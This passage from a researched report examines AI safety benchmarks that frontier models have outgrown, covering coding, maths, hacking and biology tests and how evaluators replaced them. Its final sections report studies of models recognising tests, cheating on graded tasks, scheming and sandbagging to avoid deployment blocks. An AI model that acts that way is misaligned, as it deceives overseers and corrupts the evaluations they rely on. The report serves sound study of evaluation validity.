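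In July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it and estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

For this audit, OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine the instructions, the tests and models' failed attempts, and the filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. It counted 200 as broken when AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests before a researcher made the final decision, and 249 when five engineers reviewed each task. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

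Some broken tasks could still be passed. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. But the first review found that fault in only about 30 tasks, so the model must also have met some requirements that its instructions omitted or contradicted, whether by luck, skill or memory.

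*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an outside audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The writer had raised the problem with Pro's maintainers and received no answer. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a lax test, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range. The agreement matters because OpenAI's own models were also being compared on this benchmark.

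OpenAI could have anticipated these faults. Pro's tasks, like those of SWE-bench Verified, come from changes that developers made to existing software, with tests written for one particular solution. OpenAI had explained in February how such tests reject valid work. A successor therefore needs its own audit before anyone relies on it, starting with the faults found in the old test. Checking only for leaks or only for greater difficulty is not enough. Broken tasks can even make a new test look better than it is, because they lower scores and so make it seem that models still have a long way to go.

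OpenAI named no replacement this time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June.

### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI chose to repair its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding widespread faults. The problems are original and mostly secret, ranging from undergraduate level in Tier 1 to research level in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the problems, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers.

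| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

Epoch could repair 135 of the 147 faulty problems. A mathematician who finds a wrong answer can often replace it with the right one, and the problem still tests the same skill. Repair was less promising for SWE-bench Verified, because rewriting a strict test would not stop models from reproducing the original fix if they had memorized it.

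Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version, in much the same order as before. The old version supported claims about which model was better, but it badly understated how good the models were. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the old Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because the old version's real ceiling was 57%, the model may already have been solving almost nine in ten of the sound problems, rather than the half its score suggested.

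The repaired top tier did not stay useful for long. Before the repair, the record on Tier 4 had risen from GPT-5 Pro's 13%, reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, to GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%. On the day Epoch released the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 already scored 88%, or 36 of the 41 non-public problems Epoch uses for scoring. In September, less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the new model, or 40 of the 41, and called the tier saturated. The correction was still worth making because it made older models' scores more accurate, and researchers need those scores to link this test to a harder one.

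Epoch AI was auditing its own benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI could see all the problems in Tiers 1–3 and most of their solutions, along with 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch withheld the remaining solutions and problems, so comparing scores on the shared and withheld material can help show whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign that OpenAI's access raised the scores, though it could miss a modest effect.

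Epoch AI has since released a much harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no model trained before then can have memorised a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none. For later models, Epoch plans to exclude every problem solved before the model's training data ended, and to compare all models on the problems that remain.

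The new test also has weaknesses. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. This can take far more work than the mathematics itself, so a model might find a proof and still fail. AI translated 18 of the problem statements into Lean, and Epoch is still looking for experts to review them. The fixed budget of $300 per attempt also affects the results. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

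### Sound tasks that measure the wrong thing

An audit can find faulty items, but it can't establish that the remaining ones represent the ability or harm that people care about. Even without faulty tasks, SWE-bench Verified would be a narrow test. Brand and Denain note that nearly half its tasks come from one project, Django, and that experienced engineers could fix about 90% of the bugs in under an hour. A high score would show that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python programs. It would show much less about whether the model could work autonomously on a large project, which is closer to what OpenAI's risk category covered.

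The scoring rule can also miss part of the job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed fixes from several models for 95 of the 500 tasks. They would have rejected many fixes that had passed all the tests. The maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects, though METR found that their tasks had pass rates typical of the benchmark. The tests were too lenient to measure useful work, although OpenAI's audit had found that many were so strict that they rejected fixes that removed the bug.

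Auditors of the invented hacking test could confirm that all 50 tasks are solvable, that none has leaked and that the scoring program accepts every valid solution. They would still not know whether a model that scores below 20% is unable to help with a real attack. The developer would have to compare the tasks with real attacks or run an uplift trial to find out.

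## Case reports of safety tests that models outgrew

A test that passes every audit can still stop working once models can do nearly everything in it. Between 2024 and 2026 this happened to tests of long software tasks, AI research, hacking and biology. Each time, the people who relied on the test needed other grounds for saying what a new model could not do.

### METR's time-horizon suite

METR built its time-horizon suite to measure the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The result helps evaluators judge whether a model could do AI research or run a cyberattack by itself, since a model that usually fails at a day's work is unlikely to complete a project of several weeks.

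METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve resembles the one in item response theory, with human working time as the measure of difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%.

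In December 2025 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the highest it had published. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a forum post with METR's statement, gives the model's 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the curve of success rate against task length, with a slope b of about 0.58. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the 50% horizon to locate it.

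Only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite took people eight hours or more, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. METR said in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* that a horizon above 20 hours would surprise it, based on its experience with the model and the model's results on other tests. METR was already relying on expert judgement for an upper limit because its suite had too few long tasks to set one.

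Models are easier to tell apart when a test has more long tasks. Suppose two models have curves as flat as that of Opus 4.5, but one has a horizon of 12 hours and the other 60. On ten 16-hour tasks, the first should complete 4.6 on average and the second 6.8. Either count typically varies by about 1.5 by chance, so an evaluator could easily mistake one model for the other. On a hundred such tasks, the averages would be 46 and 68, and each count would typically vary by only about 5.

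Repeating the same ten tasks helps much less than adding new ones, because a model tends to get the same result on a given task each time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third.

### What happened when METR changed the suite

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares old and new results for some of the same models, so it also works as an overlap check.

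| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The order of these models stayed the same. All the new values except the later GPT-4's lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the two suites give similar results, because the intervals account for the variation expected from a completely different set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were also in the old one.

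Estimated horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looks faster on the new suite. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A developer therefore could not use the same danger threshold for both suites. If the threshold were three hours, GPT-5 would be below it on the old suite and above it on the new one.

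METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have distorted the comparison. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes in the table. Other evaluators who replace a test could copy this step with little effort.

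The additional long tasks made the estimate more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an upper limit near 60 hours. That model could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, the test could not have ruled out that the model exceeded it, because the upper limit was well above the threshold even though the estimate was well below it.

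METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated and said METR needed longer tasks. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR thus set a limit on the suite's validity and kept using it for models below 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, METR's data still came from the same suite on 6 October 2026.

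Even below 16 hours, the scale is less certain for long tasks than for short ones. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Its tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. For these reasons, METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do the work an employee does in an eight-hour day.

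### Anthropic's tests of AI research

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research were meant to rule out the possibility that a model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher. Under the company's rules, a model with that ability required stronger safeguards. The tests consisted of well-defined problems, such as making code run faster, and Anthropic compared the results with what skilled people could do in a given number of hours. A model that could not match them presumably could not do the whole job.

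Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of most of these tests in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, that the tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher, even with three months of work on better tools for it.

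A survey covers things that the automated tests leave out, such as whether a model that is excellent at speeding up code can also decide which code is worth speeding up. The respondents had given the model real work, with vague instructions and changing priorities, and could see where it went wrong over days rather than hours.

Sixteen "no" answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the respondents are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model had crossed the threshold and each respondent had a 30% chance of noticing. If they judged independently, the chance that all 16 missed it would be about 0.3%. But they worked at the same company, with the same tools, during the same few weeks. If they all noticed or missed the same things, that chance would be close to 70%.

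The surveyed staff also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and nobody outside the company could repeat the survey. Anthropic had asked staff similar questions about earlier models, before scores on the automated tests neared the maximum. This allowed some comparison of the old and new methods, but only on models that both placed below the threshold, so it could not show that staff would recognise a model above the threshold.

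Besides using the survey, Anthropic had promised when it released Opus 4.5 to publish a sabotage risk report for each more capable model, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on a judgement about the threshold.

### Hacking tests in Britain

Models outgrew public hacking benchmarks first. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his firm's AI agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered them useless. Slater sells AI hacking tests, so he has a reason to disparage the free ones, but government testers had the same problem with their own private tests.

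The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, uses two kinds of hacking test. One is a suite of separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. The other is the cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

By May 2026 the leading models could do almost everything in the suite of separate tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which each take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth when AISI let it work longer.

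AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones. This works for tracking trends, but a low score under the limit can't rule out danger, because an attacker could let the model continue. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 40 times as many tokens and expects models would do even better with more.

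The first two ranges lasted only a little longer. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small company network without active defenders. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks. By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so anyone who had used the April failure to rule out the ability would have been wrong within weeks.

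AISI went on using The Last Ones for models that anyone can download, which are usually less capable than the best private ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one of these, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the range as the much older Claude Opus 4.5. None of them came close to finishing the range, so AISI could still use it to rank them. The results could support only limited claims about safety, though, because the ranges lack active defenders and other features of a well-protected network, as AISI notes.

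### The range that AISI expected to last

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its purpose was to find out whether models could discover their own way into a well-designed company network. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted for the attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

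The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two models had solved it in every completed run.

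| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five-hour figure in the headlines came from the fastest run. The range went from impossible to easy between one model and the next, so AISI never had a model that succeeded some of the time. A range is like a test with a single question, so it can saturate all at once. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, and AISI could use those measures to compare later models on the same range.

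A mistake in the range may partly explain why AISI's prediction was wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the external machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI had meant to test both getting in and taking over, but it mostly tested taking over. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway, so the mistake doesn't explain the difference between the models.

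AISI listed other ways in which the range was easier than a real target:

- Nobody was watching the network, and no security team responded to alarms.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The models' usual refusals were off.

The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services, which may have made it easier or harder to attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It is also no evidence that a model could evade a good security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

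AISI nevertheless described its results as a lower bound on the models' skill, since the models could do better with better software tools, a larger budget or human guidance. This is compatible with Haigh's warning that real defences may be stronger than the simulated ones.

Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to fix the router in the next version and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. This would give separate results for getting into the network and for taking it over. A model that fails from outside but succeeds from inside could still help a criminal who has already stolen an employee's password.

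Evaluators also have to read what a model did before they count a success. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. A success by cheating may be weak evidence of the skill the test was built to measure.

At least one hacking test could still measure improvement. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

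This test can rank models for some time yet, but a score of 0% in its hardest group doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% there and still took over AISI's simulated network in every completed run.

### Biology quizzes and laboratory trials

The earliest warnings that models were outgrowing safety tests came from biology. Developers wanted to rule out that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and written questions were the quickest check. LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, came out in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by experts with internet access.

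Models also outgrew AISI's own questions. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, and by the end of 2025 AISI found that the best models had far surpassed the experts in biology. AISI also pointed out that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. For example, someone who knows the right temperature for growing cells may still contaminate them.

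Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether models with high scores can help amateurs do lab work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts in AISI's studies were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI help as when they had only the internet. Writing a plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out, but the article adds that novices with AI help had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies.

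Hong and colleagues published a larger trial in February 2026 that found much less. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it.

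The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. If AI help had doubled the novices' chances from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would still have found no significant difference about three times in four.

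The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory, and that the models' above-expert scores on written questions had greatly exaggerated their usefulness.

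Hong and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict AISI's. Writing a plan mainly requires knowledge, which models have plenty of, while completing the work also requires manual skill and practice. The trial measured something closer to the harm, but it is also more out of date, because the novices did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025 and developers had released several more capable models by the time the results appeared.

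### Precautions without proof

Developers could not wait for such trials. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it could for every earlier model.

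OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking capability.

These decisions reverse the burden of proof. With the invented hacking test, a score above the 20% line left open whether the model was dangerous. Under a precautionary rule, the developer adds safeguards once the test can no longer rule out danger, without having to settle that question first. If the model turns out to be harmless, the safeguards will have caused some unnecessary refusals and delay.

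The novice trial suggests that the biology safeguards of 2025 may have come earlier than strictly necessary, but that doesn't make them a mistake. The results arrived about nine months after Anthropic's decision, and they still don't exclude an effect large enough to worry about. A developer who had waited for the trial would also have released newer models in the meantime without knowing whether the result applied to them.

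The weakness of precaution is that a developer can run out of thresholds. Once it treats a model as above one threshold, it needs a test that can rule out the next. For hacking, OpenAI went from the first threshold to the second in seven months. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its rules, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

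AISI's results came three months later. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) reports that they supported the conclusion that both Astra models had reached that level. The precautionary judgement seems to have been right, but an outside test confirmed it only after the model had been in use for some time. There is no threshold above the highest level, so once a model reaches it, what matters is whether the safeguards work.

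### What replacements cost

The simplest way to replace an outgrown test is to make a longer and harder one, but this quickly becomes expensive. If METR added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and timed two people on each task, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. That is about two years for one full-time employee, and more if some attempts fail. The work could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design.

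Building a test range costs far more than running a model on it. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, while a typical successful run on it with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore spends most of it before testing anything, and loses that investment if the next model gets everything right.

Time is an even tighter limit. At the rate METR measured for 2024 and 2025, one doubling every 89 days, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would reach 32 hours in about four months. If the new tasks took as long to prepare as Zero Energy did, the best models could complete half of them on the day they were ready. Evaluators who want a test to last have to build it for the models they expect a year later, as AISI tried to do, and accept that current models may all score zero.

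The alternatives to a harder test have different weaknesses.

| Replacement | Cost | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | a few hours of staff time | days | low, since employees judge their own company's model |
| Uplift trial | in the novice trial, 153 people and a laboratory | about eight months from first session to publication | high if outsiders run it |
| Outside testing | specialist staff and computing | one to two weeks at METR, if the tasks exist | partial, since the developer controls early access |

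Staff surveys are the only option fast enough to use for every release. They deserve the most weight when employees say that a new model can do their job, because that answer goes against their company's interest in releasing it quickly. A unanimous "no" is weaker evidence, for the same reasons as with the 16 employees at Anthropic. A developer could strengthen it by asking outside researchers who have used the model for several weeks, and by publishing the questions and individual answers.

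Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are too slow to inform decisions about the newest model. They are more useful for clearing weaker models, since a developer can use older benchmarks to compare those models with the one in the trial. The novice trial is too small to firmly support such clearances, but a larger one would inform many later ones.

Trials can also become harder to run as people come to depend on AI. METR's earlier method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers became less reliable, partly because programmers were reluctant to do some of their work without AI. METR has since considered surveys and records of ordinary work, which are easier to collect but make it harder to tell which effects AI caused.

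Outside reviewers don't share the developer's interest in releasing a model, but they often need the developer's cooperation. AISI needs access before launch for its results to inform the release, and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. Reviewers also have limited capacity. METR says it can't promise to cover every important model, and in the summer of 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models for which it had published no time horizon.

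Besides having reviewers run tests, a developer could let them read its internal test records, question its staff and publish a summary of the risks. They could check whether a low score came from poor elicitation, or whether employees who had doubts took part in the survey. A few organisations have tried this, but it is still new, and outsiders would have to trust reviewers whose evidence they can't see.

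## Where tests differ from scientific theories

Tests differ from scientific theories in important ways, so lessons from physics about superseded theories may not apply to outgrown tests. A test makes no claims, developers can train models to do well on it, and models can recognise it. Evaluators also have no quantity they can use to tell where a test stops working, as physicists can use speed for Newtonian mechanics.

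### Retiring an inference

Newton's theory makes predictions that can be wrong, such as where Mercury will be next year. A set of 50 hacking tasks makes no predictions itself, but the developer makes a claim by inferring from a score below 20% that a model can't give serious help with an attack. On Kane's view of validity, the developer may need to retire only that inference and can keep others drawn from the same scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes this approach to fixed tests, which the company still uses to compare models and catch setbacks, while warning that models may reason about how the tests are graded.

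One reply is that a test contains a theory even if nobody has written it down. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that every benchmark builds in assumptions about what an ability consists of and what counts as evidence for it. Whoever chose capture-the-flag puzzles for a hacking test assumed that real attackers need the same skills, and that assumption can be false. The tasks and the inference drawn from them can therefore be valid only within limits, just as Newton's formula is.

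Kalaitzidis suggests asking whether a system without the ability could pass the test, and whether a system with the ability could fail it. Both are good questions for a safety test. Kalaitzidis also wants the test to identify the mechanism behind a success, to separate real ability from imitation. A safety test doesn't need to do this, because a model that disables a hospital's network does the same harm even if it was only imitating a hacker.

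However, the theory inside a test is usually weak. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most AI research doesn't produce theories meant to predict results across many different experiments. In the invented hacking test, experts set the 20% line by judgement, and no equation gives its error for an untested model. Developers can borrow the idea of validity limits from physics, but they can't calculate the limits the way physicists do.

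### Training to the test

Newton's theory did not change how planets move, but a safety test can change what it measures, because developers see the scores and train their next model to improve them.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem, now called Goodhart's law, in 1975. A statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In Britain, the amount of money in the economy had followed interest rates and national income closely enough for economists to predict it. When the authorities relied on that relationship to manage the money supply in the early 1970s, it broke down.

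In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about institutions. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

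With ordinary benchmarks, both pressures push scores up. Dangerous-capability tests also face pressure in the other direction, because a low score makes it easier to release the model. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the material in a biology quiz, and its score falls from 80% to 30%. The model may still give dangerous help on topics the quiz leaves out, so the score no longer indicates the model's capability as it did before, even though no questions have leaked. A developer could also lower the score without changing the model, by putting less effort into elicitation.

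Training on graded tasks can also make a model behave differently whenever it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

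These effects set tests apart from physics more than from science in general, since economists and psychologists also study people who react to their theories. Kalaitzidis compares benchmarks to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a "looping effect", in which a classification helps to create the thing it describes. On this view, the problem goes beyond Goodhart's law because researchers gradually redefine an ability as whatever the benchmark measures. That is plausible for a vague ability like "reasoning" but less so for hacking, because whether a password has been stolen doesn't depend on the benchmark.

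The limits of a test's validity have to include dates and training history, unlike those of Newton's formula. A hacking test may be valid for one model but invalid for an equally capable one whose developer trained it on similar puzzles.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can also react to a test while taking it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two kinds apart, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents using tools. All the models guessed "test" too often.

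In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They trained o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that recognising a test made the models scheme less, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the training raised o3's rate of test awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. An increase of about two percentage points can't explain a fall of more than twelve, unless the models often recognised a test without saying so in their reasoning.

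In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for the source of this awareness. They took versions of o3 from a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training, and ran each on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Over that stage, the share of runs in which the model identified an alignment test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but the model reasoned more about graders and oversight in general there too.

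In one of their scenarios, which bears directly on dangerous-capability tests, the model answers questions after learning that a high score will stop its deployment. The model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in 1.7% of runs at the end of capability training, and the released version of o3 did so in 10.8%. On the invented hacking test, sandbagging at the higher rate would turn a true score of 22% into 19.6%, just below the danger line. Real tests don't usually tell the model that a high score will block its release, so the rate in practice may be lower, though a model could work this out for itself. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as possible, whether the model chooses to do it or a person instructs it to.

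Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing that awareness. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to "fake or suspicious content" and similar ideas, and weakened them during alignment tests. According to Longterm Wiki, stated awareness fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model had behaved better partly because it was aware of being tested. But interfering with a model's internal activity may also make it less capable, which could itself cause misbehaviour. Anthropic suppressed random patterns as a comparison, and a commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, expects better comparisons in future, using patterns chosen to reduce ability by the same amount.

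In December 2026 OpenAI said that models get better at recognising tests with each generation, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that stronger models more easily notice made-up data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

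*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Models don't always voice this suspicion, so Anthropic also examines their internal activity. It found awareness of being tested connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum writer cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how those choices changed, or even in which direction.

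It isn't obvious whether models will behave better or worse on a safety test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a safety test with records of how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent respects a warning it meets during a long task. Infobae reports that all six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

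Many of the models apparently misread the test. Some took it for a check on whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material, in which case ignoring the warning would have been correct. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed the real purpose and 22.8% when they guessed the opposite purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that it was a test, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. The matching of tests to real cases was approximate, but the experiment with stated purposes doesn't depend on it.

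A small experiment by the forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more familiar effect. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The line hints at the purpose of the test, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

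### When a correction no longer works

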